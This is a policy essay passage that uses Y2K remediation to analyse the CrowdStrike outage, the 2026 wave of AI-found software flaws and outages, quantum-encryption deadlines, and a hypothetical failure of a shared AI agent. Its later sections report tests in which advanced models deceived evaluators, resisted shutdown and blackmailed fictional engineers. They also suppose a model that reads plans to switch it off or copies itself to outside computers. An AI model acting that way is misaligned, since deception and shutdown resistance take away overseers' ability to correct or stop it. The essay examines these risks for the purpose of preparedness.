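By then 158 women had received wrong results. Chozos reports that two of them had babies with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions, while The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports four births and two abortions. Thomas says a health visitor noticed an unusual number of affected babies, but this does not fit the inquiry's timeline. Women had the blood test at 15 to 17 weeks, so those tested in early January were not due until June, after the laboratory had corrected the fault.

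A fix-on-failure approach works only if someone recognises the failure. Here the repair took 37 minutes, but recognising the need for it took almost five months, even though two experienced people had reported the problem. The Y2K programme had also failed, and its test made matters worse by giving the laboratory a reason to dismiss the warnings. The Independent quotes the inquiry's finding of "a degree of overconfidence" in the software. Waiting for others to find the fault would not have helped either, because no other British hospital used PathLAN for this purpose, according to The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*.

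### When early repair pays for itself

A simple calculation shows why the right policy differed between systems. Let R be the cost of finding and repairing a fault early, and p the chance that the system will fail if nobody does so. After a failure, the owner pays F for the repair and loses L a day for d days. If early repair always works, it is cheaper than fix on failure when

R < p(F + dL)

The break-even probability is therefore R/(F + dL). The table applies this to two imaginary systems, a bank's main ledger and an office program that prints monthly reports.

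| | Bank ledger | Report program |
|---|---|---|
| Early repair, R | $20 million | $20,000 |
| Repair after failure, F | $20 million | $5,000 |
| Loss per day, L | $10 million | $1,000 |
| Days of loss, d | 30 | 2 |
| Total cost of a failure, F + dL | $320 million | $7,000 |
| Break-even probability | 6% | Above 100% |

The bank should repair its ledger early if the chance of failure is more than about 6%. A ledger that calculated interest from two-digit years was close to certain to fail. The office should wait to repair its report program until the program fails, even if failure is certain, because the programmer will then know where to look. Repairing it early would also mean paying for a search and tests.

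The answer changes if errors go unnoticed. Suppose the report program prints plausible but wrong figures for 140 days before anyone realises, and the office loses $1,000 a day throughout. A failure then costs $5,000 + 142 × $1,000 = $147,000, and the break-even probability drops to 14%. A small program can therefore be worth repairing early if people rely on its output and cannot easily check it, as was the case for the women in Sheffield.

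Early repairs sometimes fail too. If they prevent only three-quarters of failures, the bank's break-even probability rises from 6% to 8%, which makes no practical difference. The number of other owners whose systems fail at the same time matters more. An office can expect a programmer within two days if few others need one, but if thousands of systems fail in the same week, both F and d rise for everyone.

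Quiggin and Koskinen agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Quiggin would have repaired some critical systems early, and Koskinen accepted that many smaller organisations could manage with late, improvised work. They differ over how many systems needed early repair. Quiggin's exception is too narrow because it covers only systems that must respond continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation computer. A bank that runs its ledger in overnight batches can still be ruined if the software fails, because repairing millions of lines of code takes much longer than a bank can stay closed. But many organisations treated far too many systems as needing early repair, as the Air Force did with its training CD.

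### What was reasonable in 1998

Programmers could work out in advance that the date would cause errors in ledgers and payrolls, but in 1998 nobody could estimate the probability that embedded chips would fail. Koskinen asked chip makers, equipment manufacturers, and power and telephone companies, and none of them knew how big the problem was.

Suppose a factory owner could test every controller for $1 million and would lose $30 million if the plant stopped. In 1998 the owner might reasonably have estimated a 10% chance of a stoppage. The expected loss was then $3 million, so the tests were worth buying. By late 1999, results from similar plants might have lowered the estimate to 0.1% and the expected loss to $30,000, so the same tests would have been a waste of money. Testing in 1998 and declining to test in late 1999 would both have been right given the evidence available at the time.

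In July 1998, Anderson saw a 5% chance of serious national disruption, a 15% chance of lesser failures, such as the loss of local utilities in parts of Britain, and a 20% chance that Y2K would do the economy no measurable damage. Seventeen months later, he wrote that most of the effort that went into preparations had been wasted. Much of it had gone into letters asking suppliers for assurances, and the suppliers' lawyers had drafted evasive replies. But he knew the effort had been wasted only because the university had done the survey, and he called the work "instructive rather than effective".

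The Senate committee relied on testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999 when it judged the whole effort justified. That evidence is a fair defence of decisions made up to then, but it does not justify continuing to check every minor device in the second half of 1999, after test results had sharply lowered estimates of chip failures.

Quiggin's policy could also have saved only part of the money, given when he says the decisive evidence appeared. The spending index used an IDC estimate of $34 billion for American spending in 1999, about a quarter of the $134 billion that IDC gave for the whole American effort. If the two figures are comparable, halting work at the start of 1999 would have saved at most that quarter, and less if owners had gone on repairing critical systems. He may be right that most of the total was unnecessary in hindsight, but his evidence came too late to show that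 spending most of it was unreasonable at the time.

Governments made little attempt to settle the matter afterwards. Quiggin complains that Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion but produced only a 17-page report, which did not compare costs and benefits. He recommends evaluating such programmes properly afterwards and appointing an official sceptic while they run, like the "devil's advocate" who once argued against proposed saints for the Catholic Church. He doubts that this would have prevented all the excess. A useful evaluation would have recorded what each system's owner did, what that cost and whether the system failed. Organisations could have started from their new inventories of systems.

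## Repairing shared software faults that have no known date

Everyone who repaired Y2K faults could plan their work back from 1 January 2000. An undated fault may cause a failure at any time, so its owner has no deadline to plan around. In July 2024, the owners of about 8.5 million computers learned they had such a fault when their machines crashed.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The American security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, Falcon runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 Greenwich time on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small file describing new attack methods. According to the company's analysis, published the following month, the file required Falcon to compare 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon read past the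 end of the list, and Windows crashed.

An automatic check should have caught the error, but its programmers had also assumed that there were 21 pieces of data. Earlier files of the same kind had caused no trouble because they did not use the 21st piece. CrowdStrike also sent the file to all its Windows customers at once. A trial on a few hundred machines would have exposed the fault within minutes.

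Microsoft estimated that the 8.5 million crashed machines made up less than 1% of all Windows computers. But CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres, so the public noticed immediately. Organisations that used another security program were not directly affected. A backup from a different supplier would therefore have helped, whereas in Y2K such a backup often had the same fault.

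CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the crashed ones could not stay running long enough to download the correction. They restarted, loaded the faulty file and crashed again. A technician had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, the technician also needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations kept those keys on servers that had crashed too. At ten minutes a machine, 8.5 million repairs would take

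8,500,000 × 10 / 60 = 1.4 million hours

Some machines recovered after repeated restarts, and technicians found ways to automate part of the work. CrowdStrike said on 25 July that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online. Delta Air Lines took longer to recover than its rivals because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up with all the changes. The airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

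Nobody had a role like Koskinen's. CrowdStrike and Microsoft published the repair instructions, Microsoft released a recovery tool, and the big cloud companies exchanged information about what their customers were seeing. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) passed on the instructions and warned about criminals posing as CrowdStrike's support staff. This informal arrangement was enough because one company had caused the failure and knew within about an hour how to stop it. The failure was also obvious, unlike the error in the Sheffield laboratory, and reaching the machines took most of the time.

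### The flood of flaws in 2026

A security flaw usually does no harm until an attacker uses it, so the date of the harm depends on when somebody finds the flaw. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was much better at finding such flaws than earlier models. Mogull (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos is Here* that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser in the company's own tests. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

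*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that by 13 November, researchers and companies had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 flaws in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair the flaws Mythos had found. Microsoft's monthly update in October corrected about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

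The number of disclosed flaws is a poor measure of danger. Many flaws are minor, and others are hard to exploit because other defences protect against them. Mythos found several flaws in the kernel of Linux, a widely used operating system, that an attacker could in principle have triggered remotely. After several thousand scans, however, it had not managed to use any of them in a remote attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* notes that by some measures ransomware and other destructive attacks had fallen in recent months. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, saw signs in early November that the surge in AI-prompted repairs had peaked.

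Some of the serious flaws were in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its developers released emergency repairs for two critical flaws, which researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before sites were repaired, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Some organizations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites.

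Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's unprotected decoy servers, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The lack of such reports leaves the same doubt as the quiet January of 2000, because owners may have installed the repairs in time or the flaws may have been harder to exploit than people feared.

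### The outages of 12 to 17 November

Three weeks after the PHP repairs, several large American organisations had failures within a six-day period. Most of the causes in the table come from *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's collection of each operator's statements.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services | A hidden defect, exposed by heavy load |
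| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Air traffic communications and radar feeds | A new router that flooded the network |
| 13 November | Workday | Payroll and personnel software | A backup site that wrote to live databases |
| 13 November | Anthropic | Its Claude AI services | None |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Pilots' applications, including aircraft weights | None |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Online banking and payments | A software bug |
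| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Internal classified network | Maintenance |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-in to its website and app | None |

None of the operators reported an attack. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told the House of Representatives that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

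Microsoft gave the most detailed account. Its outage lasted from 16:20 Greenwich time on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. A July update to its gateway servers, which pass users' requests to its services, had introduced the defect. Microsoft had released the update in stages over several weeks and seen no problem for more than three months, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). The company had tested the servers under load, but only on older, weaker hardware less prone to the fault.

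Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) reports that three ordinary conditions then coincided. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, the company's Teams messaging service had switched to the same gateway as email, and North American traffic was at its peak. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, so each remaining server had to carry about 1.16 times its normal share (1/0.86). As servers stopped responding, the network sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If demand had stayed the same, each server still working would have faced over five times its normal load.

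Microsoft runs two gateway systems of different design so that one can replace the other, which is the standard defence against common-mode failure. Teams had switched gateways because of a separate problem, and the switch helped to cause the outage. Workday's backup site also damaged the system it was meant to protect. A backup with a live connection to the main system can spread a failure even if it does not share the original fault.

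A contractor was replacing the FAA's copper wires with fibre-optic lines when a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, flooded the network with 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than the 25-year-old routers elsewhere could handle. KSL's *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* reports that communications and radar became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional control centres. The agency stopped all departures at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* reports that the stop lasted about five hours. The FAA then turned off the new routers of that make and went back to the old ones, which was possible only because it still had them. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee believed that the contractor had installed 400 of more than 3,600 new routers.

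### Was hurried patching to blame?

The view that rushed repairs for flaws found by AI had caused the outages soon took hold in Washington. Bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress this, according to three unnamed people whose account Stanciuc repeats from The Washington Sun. Senator Mark Warner publicly made a similar argument. On 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also blamed recent banking glitches on real-time security patching prompted by AI (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

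The evidence is strongest for the NSA. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency's network was disrupted for three days and that, according to Clayton, some systems failed to restart as expected after the PHP patching. Several other people told CBS News the same thing (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*). The agency itself mentioned only scheduled maintenance, not PHP, according to EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, since installing a patch is maintenance.

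Hochstein found no other case in which reports explicitly tied the outage to security patching. Moynihan was in a good position to know about banks, but Chase mentioned only a bug. The explanation also fits the two largest outages badly, because the FAA's contractor was modernising a network, and Microsoft's July update had gone out slowly and run for months. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything".

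The cluster may also have been partly chance. Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints, received 6.4 million American reports in the week, four times the usual number, according to Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*. But Mark Giles of Ookla, the company that runs it, saw "a bit of a coincidence". Downdetector normally records a little more than one large outage a week, and this week it recorded four. If large outages are independent and happen at a rate of λ = 1.2 a week, the chance of at least four in a given week is

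1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 3.4%

Such a week should then occur nearly twice a year. Giles said that two other weeks in the past year had been worse, so a cluster of this size was not extraordinary. The calculation cannot rule out a shared cause, and Downdetector has no information about why a service fails.

Gioino adds that no US agency publishes a running count of outages. The ICC had worked out a baseline of ordinary failures before the date change. In November 2026, the best public baseline came from a commercial website, and officials and companies explained the failures one at a time.

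### The argument over the Y2K comparison

In April, Mogull, chief analyst at the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, called the arrival of Mythos a "Y2K-level moment". He thought Y2K had gone well because governments treated it as a system-wide problem, with a hard deadline and national resources, and he wanted the same for software security. He expected installing repairs to be the main difficulty, because tens of thousands of organisations could not patch quickly, could not patch at all or did not know what software they had. He told these organisations to begin with an inventory, as GAO had told federal agencies in 1997.

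Two days later, Dash (2026), in *Y2K 2.0*, made the same comparison but noted that this time nobody knew which systems still had the equivalent of a two-digit year, and "we don’t know what date the new millennium starts". Dash, a technology writer, did not expect the US government to lead the response competently and looked instead to companies, universities, individual experts and local authorities. Mogull wanted a national effort but also warned against waiting for one, because events would move too fast.

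In 2010, when Congress was considering a cybersecurity committee modelled on his Council, Koskinen said that the Y2K work had a specific timeline and specific threats, whereas "Cybersecurity will be with us forever" (Lee, *Y2K offers lessons for cybersecurity*). He still thought that partnerships with industry and regular reports to the public would be useful. But the Council relied on staff and attention from busy agencies, which probably could not keep providing them for ten years.

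The claim that the work will never end may be too pessimistic about the present surge of flaws, because most of them are old flaws in old code, and their number is finite. Anthropic argues that strong models will eventually help defenders more than attackers because repairs are easier to spread than attacks, and Mogull agrees about the long run. Torvalds's remark about a peak would fit this view, though it is only one person's impression of one part of the software world. Programmers and AI models will still add new flaws with new code. The backlog could therefore shrink to a manageable size, but no official could know the date in advance and plan the work around it.

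A more serious objection is that announcing a security flaw also informs attackers. Even a repair released without explanation reveals the flaw, because an attacker can compare the new version of the program with the old one. By contrast, a company that announced a Y2K fault in its pump controller helped every owner of that controller and gave nobody a way to harm them. The disclosure protections of 1998 addressed companies' fear of lawsuits and would not keep attackers from learning about security flaws.

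The cybersecurity specialist Nicole Perlroth told Thompson (2026), for *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, that attackers have on average been using a flaw for seven days by the time a company releases a repair. That average presumably covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers did use. For those flaws, attacks begin before most owners of the software know about the flaw.

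Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which let selected companies and maintainers of open-source software use Mythos before the public could. This arrangement is closer to the confidential airport database than to the public lists of faulty equipment in 1999. It probably reduced the risk from attackers, but it left owners outside the group dependent on those inside. Dash worried that other AI companies would be less careful and play favourites.

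### How long to test a repair

Organisations repairing date faults in 1998 usually had time for the long tests that GAO wanted, because most of the faults would do no harm for another year or more. Someone might exploit a security flaw while its repair is still being tested, so each extra day of testing prolongs the risk.

Suppose a bank can spend t days testing a patch. Let a be the chance of a successful attack on any one day before the patch is installed, and A the loss from it. Testing lowers the chance that the patch causes an outage by b, and an outage would cost B. Ignoring the cost of the tests themselves, waiting is worthwhile when

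t × a × A < b × B

Suppose five days of testing a patch would lower a bank's chance of a $20 million outage by two percentage points. The testing is then worth $400,000. If an attack would cost $100 million, the bank should wait only if the daily chance of an attack is below 0.08%. For most Y2K faults, the daily chance of harm was close to zero until late 1999, so it made sense to test thoroughly. When attackers are already using a flaw, the bank may be right to install a barely tested patch and accept that it will sometimes cause an outage. A few failures like the NSA's could then result from a sensible policy rather than carelessness.

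Releasing a repair to a few machines first takes much less time than a full test. It would have stopped CrowdStrike's file, which crashed computers immediately. It did not help Microsoft in July because the defect appeared only under certain loads.

Regulators cannot set a common deadline for repairing flaws that nobody has found yet, but they can limit how long owners take to repair a flaw once it is known. In November 2021 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to repair flaws that attackers were known to be using, normally within two weeks for new ones. The order did not cover private companies. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the European Central Bank told the banks it supervises to repair flaws faster, and that American regulators had set no formal expectations. The FFIEC's examiners could check whether a bank had finished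 testing by June 1999, but their successors would have to check repeatedly how quickly it responds to new flaws.

### Choosing a deadline for new encryption

Governments have tried to make up for the lack of a known date by setting their own deadlines for the move to quantum-resistant encryption. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods that most websites, banks and governments have used to exchange secret keys and prove their identity, but nobody knows when one will exist. Attackers can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them once such a machine exists, so some of the harm may already have begun.

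The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether an organisation is late. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the years it needs to change its encryption, and z the years until a quantum computer can break the old methods. It is too late if

x + y > z

A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs 8 years to change its systems would be too late even if a quantum computer able to break its encryption were 25 years away. Y2K planners knew their deadline to the day, but the arrival date of such a computer is a guess, and experts' guesses differ by decades.

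In May 2022 President Biden set a goal of removing as much of this risk as feasible from US government systems by 2035. Several other bodies, including the US standards agency NIST and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, have since published their own dates.

| Set by | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2022 | 2035 | A goal for federal agencies |
| NSA, 2022 | New purchases from January 2027 | A requirement for national security systems |
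| NIST, draft of 2024 | Discourage old methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035 | Federal standards, which many companies follow by choice |
| National Cyber Security Centre, 2025 | Make a plan by 2028, move priority systems by 2031 and finish by 2035 | Guidance |
| EU governments, 2025 | Start by the end of 2026 and move high-risk systems by the end of 2030 | A joint recommendation |

Most private firms can therefore miss these dates without breaking a law, although a supplier that wants to sell to the NSA must follow its rule. Missing a date also has no visible effect. A bank that has not converted its systems will open as usual on 1 January 2036, whereas an unrepaired ledger would have begun to go wrong in January 2000. Managers also know that officials can postpone a deadline they chose themselves.

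Quantum-resistant encryption has spread fastest where system owners had to do almost nothing. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that quantum-resistant key exchange protected more than half of the traffic from human users on its network. Browser makers had turned it on in ordinary updates. In a survey that year by DigiCert, which sells digital certificates, only 5% of organisations said they had deployed quantum-safe encryption. DigiCert has an interest in making customers think they are behind, but the contrast is plausible, because a browser update does not convert a company's internal systems. Converting those requires an inventory, new equipment and agreement with partners. In 2024 the White House estimated that the change would cost federal agencies about $7.1 billion by 2035, roughly what the government spent on Y2K, without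 adjusting for inflation.

The new encryption meant to resist quantum computers is not certain to work, whereas a four-digit year was certain to solve the Year 2000 problem. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic announced around the start of December 2026 that it had broken lattice cryptography, but saw no practical consequences for today's security systems. NIST's main 2024 standards rely on lattices, mathematical grids in which certain problems seemed too hard even for quantum computers. If someone extends the result to those standards, organisations that met their deadlines early will have to change their encryption again, which will be easier for those that recorded where they use it.

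## Applying the Y2K method to a sudden AI failure

A government can choose its own deadline for replacing old encryption because the old methods still work in the meantime, but it has no such choice once a failure has begun. Suppose many organisations use the same AI model as an agent, meaning it carries out tasks in their software as well as answering questions. It approves payments for a bank, prepares medication orders for a hospital, and schedules work on a utility's power lines. At nine one morning, the model starts approving payments to the wrong accounts. By eleven it is leaving allergy warnings out of the hospital's orders, and by one it has told engineers to disconnect lines that are in use. The cause could be an update, an attacker, or something the model learned in training that only now affects what it does.

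The case is imaginary, but planners consider similar ones. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, lists frozen financial markets and cascading failures in AI-controlled infrastructure among the possible crises.

### Months against hours

The Y2K effort's main organizations and its disclosure law were in place many months before the date change, though the effort is often remembered as a late rush.

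| Step | Date | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton creates the Council | February 1998 | 23 months |
| The disclosure act becomes law | October 1998 | 14 months |
| The IY2KCC begins work | February 1999 | 11 months |
| The ICC gets a director | Spring 1999 | 8 months |

Eight months is about 5,800 hours, while in the scenario the harm reaches three sectors in four hours. The Y2K bodies also needed time to become useful. The Council published its first assessment of the sectors eleven months after Clinton created it, and the ICC was still testing its reporting system in December 1999. A body created on Tuesday afternoon could do nothing about the first day, but it could help with the recovery, which might take weeks.

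### Finding the model and stopping it

System owners spent months on their Y2K inventories. In a sudden AI failure, the model's developer may already have much of the equivalent list. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer knows which customers are sending it requests and can contact them within minutes.

That list is incomplete. The hospital may have bought its ordering software from a supplier that uses the model, in which case the developer knows only the supplier. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, nobody has a list of the copies or could make one in time. Outsiders' agents are even harder to count. Senators Maria Cantwell and Michael Rounds wrote in November, in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), that some banks cannot tell whether an agent in a customer's account is working for the customer or is a "rogue actor".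 Each organisation would therefore have to find its indirect uses of the model before anything went wrong.

Repair is harder than inventory. The developer can stop the harm by switching the model off or reverting to an earlier version, within hours if the model runs on the developer's own servers. Reverting helps only if the earlier version doesn't have the fault. If the fault has been there for a year, the developer has to find the cause, retrain the model or restrict what it may do, and then test the result, which could take weeks and might not work.

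Testing is the part of the Y2K method that carries over worst. A Y2K tester set the clock forward and watched what happened. Nobody testing the model knows what to set. Suppose that some unusual feature triggers the harmful behaviour and appears in a fraction f of all requests. The chance that n randomly chosen tests all miss it is

(1 − f)^n

If a model takes a harmful action on 1 in 100,000 requests, 10,000 random tests have a 90% chance of finding nothing. At 10 million requests a day, that model would take about 100 harmful actions daily. It would take roughly 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Tests aimed at likely triggers do better than random ones, but only if they include the actual trigger.

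An order that President Trump signed in 2026 asks the leading AI developers to let the US government test a model up to 30 days before they deploy it to other trusted partners, according to SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center of pre-release model testing*. Giving access is voluntary. The tests are for national security and cyber risks, so they could miss a fault that appears only in a hospital's ordering software.

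### Recognising one failure in three sectors

On Tuesday the bank would probably call its regulator, the hospital would call its software supplier, and the utility would call NERC. Each would at first look for a cause within its own organization. Someone has to compare the reports before anyone can respond to them as a single failure.

How much three reports mean depends on how often such errors happen anyway. Suppose that each of the three sectors has a 1 in 50 chance of reporting a serious AI error on an ordinary day. If the errors are independent, all three sectors would report one on the same day with a probability of

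(1/50)³ = 1/125,000

or about once in 340 years, so three reports would be strong evidence of a shared cause. If the ordinary chance is 1 in 3, the same coincidence has a probability of 1/27. It would then happen about once a month and mean very little. The ICC's staff worked out their baseline of ordinary failures before New Year, and an office that lacked one for AI would not know on Tuesday which of the two cases it was looking at.

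Some of the channels for this work exist. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha points to the federal agencies that are each responsible for one sector and stay in regular contact with its owners and operators. In finance, a Treasury office shares information about cyber threats and coordinates the response to incidents, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* Such offices could get the people in one sector on the telephone within an hour or two, while the Council's surveys through trade bodies would be far too slow. But Mengesha also says that nobody has authority or control across all the sectors, so nobody will compare them unless someone already has that job.

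The bank might hesitate to warn the others because the disclosure act of 1998 covered only Y2K, and company lawyers would again worry about lawsuits. Congress might pass a similar act within months and protect earlier statements, as it did then, but a lawyer deciding at noon on Tuesday can't rely on this. Unlike the announcement of a security flaw, a warning to stop using the model would give an attacker very little information, and the details can go to a smaller group.

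Compliance would in one respect be easier to check than it was for Y2K. The FDIC's examiners needed until May 1998 to judge the preparations of some 6,000 banks. On Tuesday a regulator would only need to find out whether each bank had switched the model off, and the developer could confirm this by looking for further requests. The developer could also cut off customers who did not reply, much as the card companies refused to settle payments for shops with faulty software in January 2000. Examiners would need to do the slower work before a failure, checking that a bank can disconnect the model without stopping its own payments and that its staff have tried it. Most hospitals have nobody who would visit to check this.

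### Other countries and the night watch

If an American developer runs the model itself, switching it off also protects foreign customers. National cyber agencies that already exchange warnings could alert one another within hours. Coordination between rival governments would be harder. Reuters' *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* (2026) reports that Trump said he did not want to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI. An emergency channel would require less cooperation than that, but the missile-warning centre in Colorado took over a year to arrange and was nearly abandoned because of the war over Kosovo, so governments could not negotiate an equivalent during an AI failure.

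Monitoring depends most on knowing the date. The ICC needed its borrowed staff for only a few weeks, but someone has to watch continuously for a fault with no known date. A permanent centre would need its own small staff and automatic reports.

It would also miss the errors that the ICC's colours did not show. Customers would tell the bank about lost money within hours, but a hospital might take weeks to connect a few allergic reactions with missing warnings, just as the laboratory in Sheffield took almost five months to accept that its results were wrong. So the centre might have two reports on Tuesday evening instead of three, and the hospital would keep using the model unless someone told it to stop.

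| Task | Possible within hours | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Developer's list of direct customers | Owners' records of indirect uses |
| Repair | Switching off, or going back a version | A sound earlier version; a way to work without the model |
| Coordination | Calls within one sector | An office that compares all sectors |
| Disclosure | A short warning | Legal protection for details |
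| Compliance | Asking who has switched off | Practice in switching off |
| Foreign liaison | Warnings to allies | A channel to rivals |
| Monitoring | Reports of visible failures | A baseline; checks on output that looks normal |

The middle column omits a lasting repair for a fault whose cause is unknown and a full list of downloaded copies, because nobody could produce either in that time.

At least three arrangements must therefore exist before the failure. The first is a centre like the ICC that receives reports from every sector at any hour. The second is a named person on call in each sector and at each large developer who can make decisions without asking headquarters, as Koskinen wanted the Council's members to do. The third is a list of foreign counterparts who already know who will contact them. The disclosure law should also be in place by then, because Congress cannot pass one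 within hours.

The United States closed the ICC in 2000, and its closest equivalent for AI is a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which Treasury leads in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The White House said the clearinghouse had begun to receive intelligence on vulnerabilities and prioritize patches, according to CyberScoop's *AI clearinghouse*. Gold Eagle handles software flaws that AI has found. Reports that an AI model is itself doing harm are a different kind of information and come from different people, but extending a working centre would be easier than starting another.

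### A fault that can change

The date fault was passive. It did the same thing in every copy of a program and stayed where it was until somebody removed it. Programmers understood it completely. Nobody wanted it, so a bank could remove it from its ledger software and keep using the software without losing anything.

In the scenario, the bank may have to give up the service to get rid of the fault. No programmer can point to the line that is wrong, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training. Yet the model approves thousands of payments correctly every hour, and the bank has probably reduced the staff who used to approve them.

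The failure may also change as people respond to it. An attacker behind it can try new instructions when defenders block the old ones. A model that reads staff email could come across the plan to switch it off. *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) cites controlled tests in which advanced models tried to deceive their evaluators, resist shutdown and blackmail fictional engineers. Researchers designed many such tests to provoke this behaviour, so they are poor evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. Those in charge of the response should still keep their telephone numbers, plans and messages on systems that the model cannot read, since this takes very little effort.

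It may be unclear whether there is an emergency at all. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside computers but then fails to improve itself. A Y2K manager could tell whether a program handled the year 2000 correctly, but it would be much harder to tell whether such a copy was a curiosity or the beginning of something worse, and people would have to decide while it was running.

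### Who could order a halt

The Council asked owners to repair systems they wanted to keep, so it shared their aim and never had to stop anything. In a sudden AI failure, somebody may have to tell thousands of organisations to stop using a tool that still seems to work for most of them.

Owners would often wait too long if the decision were theirs alone. Let h be the probability that the utility's copy of the model will do harm, D the damage per day if it does, and S the daily cost of working without it. Stopping is worthwhile for everyone together when

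hD > S

The utility, however, may pay only a share s of the damage, with the rest falling on its customers and neighbours. It has a financial reason to stop only when

shD > S

If stopping the model costs $200,000 (S) and the damage would be $10 million (D), the utility should stop when the chance of harm is above 2%. If it pays only a quarter of the damage, it gains by stopping only when the chance is above 8%. Between 2% and 8%, it would keep the model running at other people's expense. Owners of systems with the Y2K problem also bore only part of the damage a failure would cause, but the remedy was a repair they mostly wanted anyway.

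Some officials can halt activity in their own sectors. The FAA stopped departures across the country in November 2026, and bank regulators can give orders to banks. But nobody has a general power to halt civilian AI. The developer comes closest, since it can turn off the model on its own servers for every customer at once, but it can't turn off downloaded copies. If it shut down the model, it would lose revenue and might be sued by customers whose copies had done no harm.

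Wasinger and Yang want Congress to create a public power of this kind. The government could order data centres to stop dangerous computing, and operators would have to be able to comply, because cutting the electricity is not enough when a site has its own generators. They also want chips to include features that could disable the chips when the law required it. Since a threat may develop in "hours, not weeks", Congress would define the triggers in advance. An independent body would authorise each shutdown quickly, courts and Congress would review it afterwards, and the order would expire automatically.

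Their brake would not help in this scenario. They reserve it for an imminent, independently verified existential threat, and misdirected payments and dangerous switching orders fall far short of that. A lower threshold would cover the scenario but make abuse and false alarms more likely. Requiring extraordinary evidence also conflicts somewhat with deciding within hours, when on Tuesday nobody is even sure that the three failures are connected.

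A halt could also do a lot of damage. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a simultaneous failure at the major AI providers could bring down services from banking to food distribution. Deliberately switching off a widely used model would have some of the same effects, because every customer would lose it at once. Many would turn to a second provider, which might not have enough server capacity. A power to halt is therefore useful only to the extent that system owners can work without the model. Y2K contingency planning still directly applies here. In 1999, for example, hospitals prepared for computer failures by drilling with printed lists of free beds.

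### The dispute over the comparison

The most hopeful use of the precedent is *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a forum post by a specialist in software maintenance. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. The post presents Y2K as a case of successful international coordination against a technical danger and contrasts it with the response to COVID-19, which the writer grades as a "solid F". The writer hopes that the race to build very capable AI will go more like Y2K.

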